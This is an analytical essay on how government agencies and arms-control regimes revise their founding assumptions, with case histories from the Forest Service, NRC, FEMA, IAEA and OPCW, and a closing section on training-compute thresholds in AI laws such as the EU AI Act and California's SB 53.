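Lewis stresses that the federal government rarely gives up an activity once a law authorises it. The National Biological Service lost its independence in the mid-1990s, but most of its staff and functions moved to the US Geological Survey. A mission can also end with its agency, as most of the Bureau of Mines' functions did when it closed in 1995. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, closed in the same year. According to Carpenter and Lewis, many Republicans resented its expansion into areas outside its original charter, such as health care. That expansion seems to have contributed to its closure.

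Boin and colleagues' 2016 study is unusual because it measures missions directly. They compared each agency's entry in the Government Manual from year to year and counted the purposes that appeared or disappeared. Of the 142 agencies, 42 never changed their mission statement, and 13 changed it at least 20 times.

The 42 unchanged statements are weak evidence of stubbornness. Some agencies had little time to change, since 22 of the 142 lasted no more than five years, and others may have met no evidence that called for a change. Frequent revisions are also hard to interpret. Boin and colleagues count two changes in a year as "major", but an agency can add two duties without changing its theory of risk. They also warn that a mission statement may hide what an organization really does.

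Boin and colleagues' most useful finding is that agencies that changed their mission in the year before Congress passed a law affecting them had more than seven times the usual risk of termination. Those that changed it two years after such a law had about an eighth of the usual risk. The researchers conclude that waiting for a clear order may be best for an agency's survival. If so, officials who come to doubt their founding theory have a reason to keep quiet until legislators doubt it too. The causation could run the other way, though, because an agency already in trouble may rewrite its mission to try to save itself. Changes ahead of a law are also rare, appearing in about 1 per cent of agency-years.

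None of these studies records whether an agency faced contrary evidence. Case histories do, and four well-known ones give quite different answers.

### The Forest Service and fire

The US Forest Service was founded in 1905. Five years later, fires in Idaho and Montana burned about three million acres and killed more than 80 people. The agency's leaders came to see all fire as a threat to forests. In 1935 they adopted the "10 a.m. policy", which required crews to control every fire by ten o'clock on the morning after it was reported.

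By the 1920s H. H. Chapman, a forester at Yale, was already arguing that the longleaf pine of the American South needs regular fire to reproduce. *Fire and Water* (1962), by the political scientist Ashley Schiff, recounts how the Forest Service resisted such evidence, including findings by its own researchers. In 1943 the Forest Service allowed deliberate burning in southern national forests. That same year Harold Weaver, a forester in the federal Indian Service, argued that ponderosa pine forests in the West also depended on fire. Without frequent small fires, brush and young trees build up and feed much larger ones. The Forest Service let some fires burn in wilderness areas from the early 1970s, and it dropped the 10 a.m. policy in 1978.

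The history meets all four conditions for resistance, at least for the dry western forests from around the 1950s on. Evidence existed, the Forest Service's own experts knew about it, and the national rule stayed the same even though the evidence warranted a change of category, from fighting fire to managing it. In the 1920s, the Service could fairly cite weak evidence, because results from southern pine don't carry over to a wet forest in Washington State. By the 1960s it no longer could, and the National Park Service, which managed similar forests, changed its policy a decade before the Forest Service did.

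The 1978 revision changed written policy substantially, but crews still put out the great majority of fires while they are small. This may have causes other than loyalty to an old theory. Many more people now live beside the forests, and a manager who lets a fire burn takes the blame if it reaches a town. In 2022 the Service paused deliberate burning nationwide for 90 days after its own burns escaped and started the largest wildfire in New Mexico's recorded history.

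### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the small leak

When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) opened in 1975, it inherited a theory of how reactors fail. Its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, had built much of its safety review around a sudden break in the largest cooling pipe. If a plant's emergency cooling could handle that break, regulators tended to assume it could handle anything smaller.

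Later that year the NRC published the *Reactor Safety Study*, led by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. His team traced chains of component failures and human errors and estimated the probability of each. They found that small leaks, disturbances in normal operation and operator mistakes contributed more to the risk of a core melting than large pipe breaks did. In 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators cut back the emergency water because an instrument reading made the system appear too full. They noticed the open valve in time. On 28 March 1979, a similar valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators there made the same mistake but took much longer to correct it, and about half the core melted.

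The NRC's experts knew of the contrary evidence because the agency had published it. It is more debatable whether the weakness of that evidence excuses the NRC. In 1978 a review group appointed by the NRC concluded that Rasmussen's team had understated the uncertainty of its estimates, and in January 1979 the commissioners withdrew their endorsement of the study's summary. But the reviewers supported wider use of the method, and their criticism of the estimates gave little reason to ignore small leaks. The Davis-Besse incident had shown, without any calculation, that the sequence could happen. Three and a half years is a short time for a regulator to rebuild its rules, but the NRC could have warned operators about a stuck valve in that time.

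This counts as resistance, but it was brief and fairly narrow. The presidential commission on the accident, chaired by John Kemeny, criticised the concentration on large breaks and the neglect of human performance. The NRC then demanded better operator training, clearer control rooms and new emergency procedures, and it set up an office to study operating experience. It kept the large-break rules and added to them. Its mission had always been to protect the public from reactor accidents, and that stayed the same, but its account of what causes them changed. A study that recorded only missions would have missed this change.

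### FEMA and the wrong disaster

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) shows that an agency can move away from its founding theory. President Carter created it in 1979 by combining civil defence against nuclear attack with relief for floods, storms and earthquakes. During the 1980s its leaders focused largely on nuclear war. After a slow response to Hurricane Andrew in 1992, a new director, James Lee Witt, shifted the agency's focus to natural disasters and to reducing damage in advance.

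The attacks of September 2001 changed FEMA's direction again. The agency joined the new Department of Homeland Security in 2003, and Congress put most new preparedness money into preparing for terrorism. In 2005 the main grant for state and local emergency managers, which covered all hazards, came to roughly $180 million, while programmes aimed chiefly at terrorism received more than $2 billion. In 2004, thirteen months before Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, FEMA had paid for an exercise called "Hurricane Pam", in which officials worked through a flood in the city after a strong hurricane.

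If the founding theory is the one from 1979, FEMA does not meet the test for resistance, because it had changed its priorities at least twice. If the terrorism programmes of 2002 are instead treated as a new regime with its own theory, the exercise was contrary evidence that the regime's experts knew about, but a year is too short to show that anyone resisted it. A better reading is that legislators overreacted to one terrible and recent event. Levitt and March warned of this error, and a rule that made agencies change their theories faster would have made it worse.

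The budget doesn't explain everything that went wrong, either. The levees in New Orleans failed partly because of faulty design and construction, and state and city officials also made serious mistakes. In 2006 Congress returned preparedness to FEMA, another change of direction after a disaster.

### The March of Dimes after polio

The March of Dimes is a charity, so it shows what an organization can do when it doesn't need a legislature's permission. President Roosevelt founded it in 1938 as the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, to fight polio. It raised small donations through a network of volunteers, paid for Jonas Salk's work on a vaccine and organized the 1954 field trial. In April 1955 the trial's director announced that the vaccine worked.

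Rather than close, the foundation took up birth defects in 1958, along with arthritis for a time, and later premature birth. The sociologist David Sills had studied its volunteers while polio was still their cause, and in *The Volunteers* (1957) he predicted that the foundation would find a new goal. He thought the volunteers valued it for more than its fight against one disease.

This is a change at the deepest level, since the organization now exists to prevent a different harm. The foundation needed a new mission because the old one had succeeded, not because its theory was mistaken. It had been right that a virus caused the harm and that a vaccine could stop it. It kept its methods (local volunteers, small gifts, and research grants). Charities also face a pressure that few agencies do, because donors stop giving to fight a disease that has nearly disappeared. A regulator whose hazard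 has nearly disappeared can credit its own work and may well keep its budget.

### What four histories can establish

The four cases show that some organizations keep their founding theories and some don't. Historians can also use them to trace mechanisms, by reading the memos to see who knew what. Like the case studies of path dependence, they can't show how common resistance is, since people know them for their endings. The political scientist Barbara Geddes argued more generally in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (1990) that researchers who pick cases by their outcome can easily mistake a feature of the cases for a cause of the outcome.

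An invented example shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose 200 agencies meet evidence against their theories, and 20 of them resist it. Ten of those 20 later have a famous disaster, as do nine of the other 180. Someone who read the inquiries into all 19 disasters would conclude that about half of all agencies resist evidence, when only a tenth do.

Inquiries distort the record of warnings too. After an accident, investigators search the files for anyone who predicted it, and in a large agency they will usually find someone. Nobody does the same search for warnings about accidents that never happened, so the evidence an agency ignored looks clearer afterwards than it did at the time. Even if the four cases were a random sample, two resisters among them would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 7 to 93 per cent.

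A fair sample would begin with every agency founded in a given period, including short-lived ones. Researchers would record each agency's founding theory from its statute and early records before learning what became of the agency. They would then look for evidence against the theory in sources that don't depend on a disaster, such as reports from scientific academies, and keep only the agencies that faced such evidence. They would measure how long each agency took to revise its rules and how much it changed them, counting an agency that hadn't yet revised its rules as unfinished rather than as a permanent failure. They would have to follow functions through mergers and renamings, so that the Surface Transportation Board counts as a continuation of the Interstate Commerce Commission. They would also need to check budgets and staff time, because practice can change much less than rules do,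 as it did at the Forest Service.

If 30 per cent of 50 such agencies resisted, the margin of error would be about 13 percentage points either way, which is small enough to tell a rare failing from a normal one. Boin and colleagues' 142 agencies would be a reasonable place to start, since their mission statements are already coded, but someone would still have to date the contrary evidence for each agency and judge how strong it was at the time. Two careful people could easily disagree about that, as the argument over Rasmussen's estimates suggests.

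## How did nuclear and chemical weapons treaties handle dangers they had not foreseen?

After Three Mile Island, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could rewrite its rules on its own authority, but an international inspectorate needs the consent of its member states to do the same, and one of them may be the state breaking the rules. Two arms-control regimes have had to revise their rules under this constraint. In 1991 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) discovered that Iraq had a secret nuclear weapons programme, part of it in buildings next to those that inspectors visited. In 2018 someone in England used a nerve agent that was not on the lists of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

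### Safeguards before 1991

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons must accept IAEA safeguards, a system of accounts and inspections for all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities. IAEA members negotiated a model safeguards agreement in 1970 and 1971. According to *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010), the negotiators regarded obtaining nuclear material as the main obstacle to building a bomb, so they concentrated on stopping states from diverting it from civilian plants.

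Each government declared its nuclear material and the facilities that held it. Inspectors took measurements at "strategic points" agreed in advance to check whether a "significant quantity", roughly enough for one bomb, was missing. The system worked within these limits. Rosenthal and colleagues report no significant diversion of declared material under an NPT agreement.

The opening paragraphs of the IAEA's model safeguards agreement applied to all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities, so they covered both whether a state's declaration was correct and whether it left anything out. The detailed procedures mostly checked that the declared material was where it should be. Inspectors had no routine access to other parts of a site, and most of the procedures didn't apply to uranium that was not yet pure enough for fuel or enrichment. Exporters didn't have to tell the IAEA about equipment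 they sold. Governments didn't have to submit a new plant's design until 180 days before nuclear material arrived there. Some of these limits kept the system affordable in 1970, but they became harder to justify as enrichment technology grew cheaper and the rules stayed the same.

### What the inspectors missed in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations Security Council gave the IAEA far wider inspection rights in Iraq than the safeguards agreement did. At the Al Tuwaitha research centre, Iraq had declared two reactors and a fuel laboratory. Inspectors learned that Iraqi scientists had used other buildings on the site to separate plutonium and to test equipment for enriching uranium with magnets. There were larger plants elsewhere in the country.

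Iraq had benefited from nearly every gap in the procedures. It produced more than 100 tons of uranium concentrate that was too impure to require routine reporting and fed it into a secret conversion plant. Foreign suppliers sold it centrifuge parts and special power supplies without notifying the IAEA. Iraq broke its agreement by hiding nuclear material, but some of its unfinished plants were still legal because the 180-day deadline had not arrived.

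The IAEA also had powers that it hardly used. It could request a special inspection beyond the usual locations if it judged its information inadequate. Before 1993 it had carried out only one, in Romania, at the invitation of a government that wanted to clear up its predecessor's activities. Officials had come to see special inspections as confrontational. The IAEA could also recheck the design of a plant already in operation, but rarely did, and it did not systematically review published information.

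Rosenthal and colleagues suggest that the IAEA tacitly relied on its members' intelligence services to report any cheating. The services did not, even in the year before the war, when governments were intercepting purchases for Iraq's centrifuges. At least one government suspected the enrichment site at Al Tarmiya. Rosenthal and colleagues doubt that the IAEA could have justified a special inspection without much stronger evidence, even if that government had shared its suspicion.

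This history doesn't meet the test for resistance to evidence, because the IAEA's experts seem not to have had the evidence. But the regime partly caused their ignorance, just as the agency in the monitoring model doesn't learn of hazard B because it never looks for it.

### From "93+2" to the Additional Protocol

Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, called for stronger safeguards as soon as the Iraqi violations were discovered. He began with powers the agency already had. In February 1992 its 35-nation Board of Governors reaffirmed the agency's right to carry out special inspections but added that they "should only occur on rare occasions". The Board also asked governments to submit preliminary designs as soon as they decided to build a plant.

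In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated less than 100 grams of plutonium in a single campaign, but the IAEA's samples indicated several campaigns. American satellite images also showed two apparent waste stores that North Korea had not declared. Blix requested a special inspection, North Korea refused, and the Board reported it to the Security Council. The inspectors had found the discrepancy under the same kind of agreement that had failed in Iraq, which suggests that much of the earlier failure came from habit rather than the agreement's terms. However, it helped the inspectors that the suspect buildings stood close to declared ones, and their success did not make North Korea comply.

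In 1993 the IAEA set up Programme 93+2, a planned two-year review of possible reforms. Its staff studied the reforms' cost, legality and technical value and tested some of them. The IAEA divides the resulting measures into those it could carry out under existing agreements and those that needed new legal authority. The first group included environmental sampling, such as taking swabs that pick up tiny traces of uranium, which the Board accepted in 1995 wherever inspectors already had access.

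The measures that needed new authority went into a draft treaty text in June 1996. A committee open to all member states negotiated the text from July 1996 to April 1997, and the Board approved it as the Model Additional Protocol in May 1997. A state that adopts the Protocol must report on its nuclear activities from uranium mines to waste, including some research and manufacturing that involve no nuclear material. Inspectors can go to any building on a declared site, and they can seek access elsewhere to resolve a question. On the scale of four levels of revision, this changed the category that the regime regulates, from declared material to a state's whole nuclear programme, but the harm to prevent was still the spread of nuclear weapons.

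Governments with large nuclear industries worried about cost and intrusion. The negotiators left out equipment with both nuclear and other uses, and they required routine reports of exports but not imports. Rosenthal and colleagues cite an account by Oliver Meier in which Germany stalled until President Clinton telephoned Chancellor Kohl. Rosenthal and colleagues also list circumstances that reformers can't count on, including Iraq's inability to influence the discussions after its defeat. A violator with more allies might have weakened the protocol or stopped it.

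### Who has accepted the correction?

In June 2026, Japan told the IAEA's Board that 140 states had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force. A year earlier, the IAEA counted 138 such states and six others, mainly the recognised nuclear powers, that had a protocol but no comprehensive agreement.

At the end of 2024, 47 states had a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA but no Additional Protocol in force, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*. Most of them have little nuclear industry, but the group includes Argentina, Brazil and Egypt. The IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* (2024) shows that Algeria signed a protocol in 2018 but had not brought it into force by the end of 2024. Brazil opposes making the protocol, a voluntary measure, the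 standard for every state, according to Hiroshima for Peace, a Japanese disarmament project. Iran applied its protocol provisionally from January 2016 and stopped in February 2021. Israel and Pakistan never joined the NPT and accept inspections only of particular items.

The protocol binds a state only once it is in force there, so the correction is weakest where a government has something to hide. Hiroshima for Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* explains that a state that carries out both its safeguards agreement and the protocol can receive a "broader conclusion" that all its nuclear material is in peaceful use. The IAEA had reached that conclusion for 72 countries by the end of 2020. Without a protocol, it normally confirms only that declared material is in peaceful use. Refusal is therefore visible, and it can make dealing with nuclear suppliers harder. The Center for Arms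 Control and Non-Proliferation notes that some states adopt the protocol to meet suppliers' conditions.

Even a simple correction can take decades. States with very little nuclear material can sign a small quantities protocol, which suspends most inspection duties. In 2005 the IAEA's Board judged the original version a weakness in the safeguards system and approved a stricter one. The IAEA stopped drawing safeguards conclusions for states that kept the old text, but 15 of them still had it at the end of 2024.

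### A ban on every toxic weapon and a list of some

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, counts any toxic chemical as a chemical weapon unless someone intends it for a permitted purpose and holds it in types and quantities that fit that purpose. For example, chlorine is legal for treating water but is a chemical weapon if someone intends to gas soldiers with it. The Arms Control Association credits this rule, known as the general-purpose criterion, with keeping the treaty relevant as circumstances change.

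Three lists, called schedules, determine which chemicals states must declare and which facilities the OPCW inspects. Schedule 1 has the strictest rules and contains known warfare agents and their ingredients, most of which have few other uses. An unlisted chemical can therefore be an illegal weapon even though inspectors are not looking for it.

Novichoks, a group of nerve agents that Soviet scientists reportedly developed during the Cold War, fell into that gap. Kelle (2022), in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, recounts that the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board considered them in 2011. Published accounts disagreed about their chemical structures, and the board could not verify any of them. This weak evidence largely explains why the schedules stayed unchanged. But the board depended heavily on what governments chose to disclose. When the OPCW asked its members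 for information on new nerve agents in 2018, only Russia publicly acknowledged replying.

### From Salisbury to Schedule 1

On 4 March 2018 someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury. Britain identified the substance as a novichok and blamed Russia, which denied involvement. Laboratories working for the OPCW confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical, though the OPCW's report avoided the word "novichok". In June the same substance poisoned two people in nearby Amesbury, killing one.

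The Chemical Weapons Convention can be changed in two ways. An ordinary amendment requires a special conference and then ratification by states. A technical change to an annex follows a shorter route under Article XV, which the OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) cites as the basis for the novichok decision. A member proposes the change, the director-general evaluates it, and the Executive Council makes a recommendation, which stands if no member objects within 90 days. If a member objects, the full conference of member states decides, by a two-thirds majority if it can't reach consensus, so one objector can delay a change but can't veto it alone. An approved change binds every member 180 days after notification, without ratification.

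In October 2018, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands submitted a proposal covering two families of molecules in which four positions can vary. Two of the positions can each hold hydrogen or any of 879 carbon groups, for 880 options each. The other two are attached to the same nitrogen atom, so their order doesn't matter, and together they allow 386,760 combinations. The description therefore covers about 300 billion possible molecules (880 × 880 × 386,760), not counting ring-shaped groups and salts. Russia objected that some of these might not be very toxic and that two families might still be too few. Its own version included only seven molecules from the two families, along with three other groups of chemicals.

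In January 2019 the Executive Council recommended the joint proposal by consensus, although Russia dissociated itself from the decision. In February the Council rejected the Russian package, largely because one group of chemicals did not meet the criteria for Schedule 1. Russia then objected to the January decision and Burundi to the February one, which sent both proposals to the full conference. Russia dropped the disputed group, and on 27 November the conference adopted the joint proposal and the rest of Russia's package together.

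The new entries in Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect on 7 June 2020, according to Costanzi Research's *CWC Schedule 1 Amendment*. The convention had no explicit rules for declaring chemicals added to its lists later, so the OPCW secretariat supplied them in its *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020).

About ten weeks after the entries took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. The OPCW found a nerve agent that combined features of two of the new entries but fell under neither.

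### Depth and speed

| | Nuclear safeguards | Chemical schedules |
|---|---|---|
| Level of revision | Category | List |
| Decisive evidence | Iraq, 1991 | Salisbury, March 2018 |
| Agreement on a new text | May 1997, about six years later | November 2019, about 21 months later |
| Entry into force | State by state, 140 with both instruments by June 2026 | All members at once, June 2020 |

The chemical regime was faster, but its revision was shallower and its procedure easier, so the comparison can't show which of these explains its speed. The IAEA's Board was even faster when it used existing powers, making its first corrections less than a year after the discoveries in Iraq. The length of a delay also depends on the starting point chosen. The OPCW's delay grows to more than eight years if counted from the advisory board's discussion in 2011.

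The nuclear and chemical weapons regimes both revised their rules, which counts against a strong version of the hypothesis that regimes keep their founding theories. But the nuclear regime did so only after a war had exposed the problem, and the chemical regime only after an attempted murder had.

### What the broad definition can and can't do

If the convention only listed banned chemicals, a government could design a poison that no rule forbids. The general-purpose criterion prevents this, so the agents used against Skripal and Navalny were illegal weapons even though no schedule contained them. The criterion also let the OPCW respond to new kinds of users. The convention's negotiators in the 1980s thought mainly of war between states, and the text doesn't mention terrorists. In December 2001, three months after the attacks on the United States, OPCW members set up a working group on terrorism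 without amending the convention. Kelle thinks members should now reaffirm that the criterion covers more than war between states, since governments may come to see poison as a useful means of assassination.

The definition is much less useful for finding a weapon. The NPT had a similar weakness, because its obligation covered all nuclear material and Iraq still hid some for years. Broader list entries help, but an entry covering billions of molecules still did not include the agent used on Navalny. Kelle adds that officials who aren't chemists will struggle to tell whether a compound belongs to a listed family. A broad definition also covers only its own subject. Before 1997, the IAEA's reporting rules did not cover a workshop that made centrifuge parts without handling uranium, because the agreement, however broad, applied only to nuclear material.

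Enforcement remains a political decision even when the law is clear. After the Navalny poisoning, Russia proposed a visit by OPCW experts that never took place. In October 2021 Britain and 44 other states put formal questions to Russia, which Kelle says it did not address in its reply. A group of 55 states repeated the request in November but did not demand a challenge inspection, the convention's strongest tool for checking compliance. Kelle doubts an inspection would have proved who was responsible and expects it would have further divided the OPCW's members. The IAEA's special inspections had gone largely unused before 1991 for a similar reason.

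## What happens when law measures AI danger by training compute?

Nuclear inspectors count plutonium and enriched uranium because a bomb needs one or the other and instruments can measure both. Several AI laws use training compute as a measure of danger for similar reasons. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that officials can quantify compute and detect its use, governments can deny access to it, and only a few companies make the chips. Iraq exploited the gap between the material that inspectors counted and the programme they feared. There is a similar gap between the compute measured under AI laws and the capabilities that worry legislators, and it has widened since 2024.

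### From a theory to a number

The scale theory rests on the finding that as training compute grows, a model's loss (roughly, its average error in predicting text) falls at a fairly predictable rate. Heim and Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* that models with lower loss tend to do better at useful tasks, and that a more capable model can do more damage if someone misuses it or if it pursues the wrong goals. More people will also rely on it, so its failures matter more. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* adds that more capable models probably have dangerous abilities that nobody has seen in existing ones. Compute is a useful measure for that risk because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test.

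Heim and Koessler acknowledge that compute is an imperfect predictor of loss, as loss is of capability and capability is of risk. If each of these three correlations were 0.8 and compute affected risk only through this chain, the correlation between compute and risk would be about 0.5 (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), which is useful but far from precise.

In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies to notify the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Companies also had to report how they protected each model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, and share the results of tests in which people tried to make it misbehave. The order set a threshold a thousand times lower, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequences, so its drafters evidently thought factors other than total compute mattered too.

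Article 51 of the EU's AI Act sets a lower general threshold and presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Commission can also designate a model on other grounds. The criteria, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, include benchmark results, autonomy, the number of users and availability to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

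California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, sets its threshold at 10^26 training operations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), anyone who has trained or started training a general-purpose model above that threshold is a "frontier developer" and must publish basic information about each new model and report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. Only "large" frontier developers, whose corporate groups had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as the risk that one incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight,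 or the model escaping the control of its developer or user.

New York's RAISE Act has used the same two tests since a bill from the New York State Senate (2026) replaced its original text. The act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

| Rule | Training compute | Other test | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26, or 10^23 for biological-sequence models | None for models | Revoked in January 2025 |
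| EU AI Act, Article 51 | 10^25 | The Commission can designate models on other criteria | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | Enacted in September 2025 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | Takes effect in January 2027 |

### Which side of the line is a model on?

The usual estimate of training compute is 6 × parameters × training tokens. Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it learns from. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter.

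A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations to train. This is 3.6 times the EU threshold but about a third of the American one. Meta's Llama 3 405B is about this size, and Austria's regulator estimates that its training took 3.8 × 10^25 operations, according to the German article *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting chips for 10^25 operations costs about $7 million, so the 400-billion-parameter model would cost about $25 million. They call their estimate optimistic, and it excludes staff and experiments.

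Some models use only part of their network at a time, and the formula counts only the parameters in use. DeepSeek's R1 uses only about 37 billion of its parameters for each token, so its initial training on about 15 trillion tokens comes to 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU threshold. In January 2025, DeepSeek reported that R1 performed nearly as well as OpenAI's o1, then among the strongest models in mathematics and coding.

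### How developers get more from less training

Even the largest developers don't always build their best model with their largest training run. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that it probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Earlier GPT models had each used roughly a hundred times as much as the one before. If GPT-5 had continued that trend, it would have needed about 10^27 operations, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

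Epoch AI attributes the change to post-training. In pre-training, a model learns to predict text from a huge collection of it, and in post-training, the developer adjusts the model for particular kinds of work. Until about September 2024, developers typically used a hundred times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. New methods for teaching models to reason then made post-training so effective that developers could cut pre-training about tenfold and get the same performance. In Epoch AI's example, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could instead spend $20 million and $2 million. This cuts the total to about a ninth, so a model that once needed 10^26 operations would need about 1.1 × 10^25, far below the American threshold and just above the European one.

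The tenfold figure is rough and varies by benchmark. The GPT-5 comparison covers only the final training run, and Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 when experiments are included. Epoch AI also expects growth in training compute to resume, because once post-training accounts for a large share of the total, further gains will require more compute again. It predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more than GPT-4.5. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but companies rarely publish compute figures, so outsiders can't easily check the prediction.

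Fine-tuning, a common kind of post-training, was already a problem for compute thresholds. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that post-training improvements can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, while fine-tuning usually takes about 1 per cent of the compute used in pre-training. They recommended not counting fine-tuning compute because the amount is small and other companies often do the fine-tuning. SB 53 and a recital in the EU Act include it, which looks like the better choice now that post-training has grown. But including it doesn't solve the problem. If fine-tuning adds 1 per cent to a model trained with 9.5 × 10^25 operations, the total is about 9.6 × 10^25, still below the 10^26 threshold, even if the improvement is equivalent to a fivefold increase in training compute.

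Developers can also improve results by using more compute at inference, when the model runs. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, works through a problem before answering and generally does better with more time. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives the example of a capability that requires 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10^24 in one that makes many attempts or reasons for longer. It finds that none of the existing compute rules it compares attaches a duty to inference. However, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) observes that a GPT-4-level model might make little use of 100,000 times its normal inference compute without substantial further research.

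*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* suggests adding the two kinds of compute on a logarithmic scale:

score = a × log(training compute) + b × log(inference compute)

The weights a and b set how much each kind of compute counts. If they are equal, a developer can cut training compute tenfold, raise inference compute tenfold and get the same score. The score probably tracks capability better than training compute alone, but it is hard to use for deciding what a law covers. Customers decide how long a model runs, so the same model could be above the threshold for one customer and below it for another. The developer can't know before training how customers will use the model.

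In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* points out that the student may be nearly as capable as the teacher even if training it takes fewer than 10^25 operations. The EU Act could still place such a model in its systemic-risk category because of its benchmark results, but SB 53 has no equivalent provision.

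Finally, better algorithms and data reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability. If the requirement falls threefold each year, a capability that took 10^25 operations needs about 1.1 × 10^24 two years later, or about 2.8 × 10^23 if the requirement falls sixfold each year. A capability that first appears at 10^26 would drop below the EU threshold after about 2.1 years at the slower rate and 1.3 years at the faster one. In *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, Epoch AI expects capabilities to spread even faster, with those at the frontier becoming widely available in less than a year, some of them in models that run on a personal computer.

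### Should the line go up or down?

More models are exceeding fixed compute thresholds, even as models below those thresholds gain capabilities that used to require more compute. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and 81 will exceed 10^26. Over time, a fixed threshold therefore covers more models that are far from the frontier and misses more models with abilities that once worried its drafters. Raising the threshold would exclude some of the models far from the frontier, but it would also miss even more of the models with those abilities.

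Whether the compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on how danger is defined in the scale theory. If the danger is a particular ability, such as helping a novice make a pathogen, the threshold should fall, because the compute needed for that ability falls each year. If the danger is that the most advanced models might have unexpected abilities, the threshold should rise with the compute used to train those models. It could also rise if experience shows that models near the threshold are fairly harmless, or if society gets better at coping with them.

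The EU Act mostly takes the second view. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111* defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. California's legislators also aimed their definition at the frontier, but they declared in SB 53 that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future, and that more legislation might be needed then.

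### Is a crude first filter good enough?

Well before o1 and GPT-5, Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) called compute thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI developer Cohere, argues that no government has justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over any other number. Proposals for AI treaties support her argument. Four of those that *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares would ban training above a set amount of compute, which ranges from 10^24 to 10^27.

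Hooker also shows that small models often beat much larger ones on a public leaderboard. Llama 3 8B beats Falcon 180B, which has more than 22 times as many parameters. But training compute also depends on the amount of training data, and Meta trained Llama on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developers used about 3.5 trillion. By the usual formula, training took 7.2 × 10^23 operations for Llama and 3.8 × 10^24 for Falcon, only about five times as many. The comparison still supports Hooker, but less strongly than the difference in parameters suggests. The leaderboard also tests general skills, so it doesn't show which model is more dangerous.

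She proposes a threshold that adjusts each year to a percentile of the models released, together with an index of several measures of risk. Using a percentile would keep the threshold current, but developers would find it harder to know before training whether the rules will apply to them. Some models would also exceed the threshold every year, even if none were dangerous.

Heim and Koessler agree that compute is a crude measure and say it should only be a first filter. Regulators can use it to find models that deserve a closer look, then test those models to decide what protection they need. Such a filter should be cheap to measure, available early and hard to manipulate, and compute does well on all three. The EU's rules for online platforms work similarly. A platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess its risks, although having many users doesn't prove that it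 is harmful.

A crude compute threshold is easiest to justify when the duties it triggers are light. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that requiring developers to register large models has little downside, and that compute and cost may be the only workable measures until governments can evaluate models themselves. That seems right for the reporting duties in SB 53, but a ban on training above 10^24 FLOP would need much better evidence.

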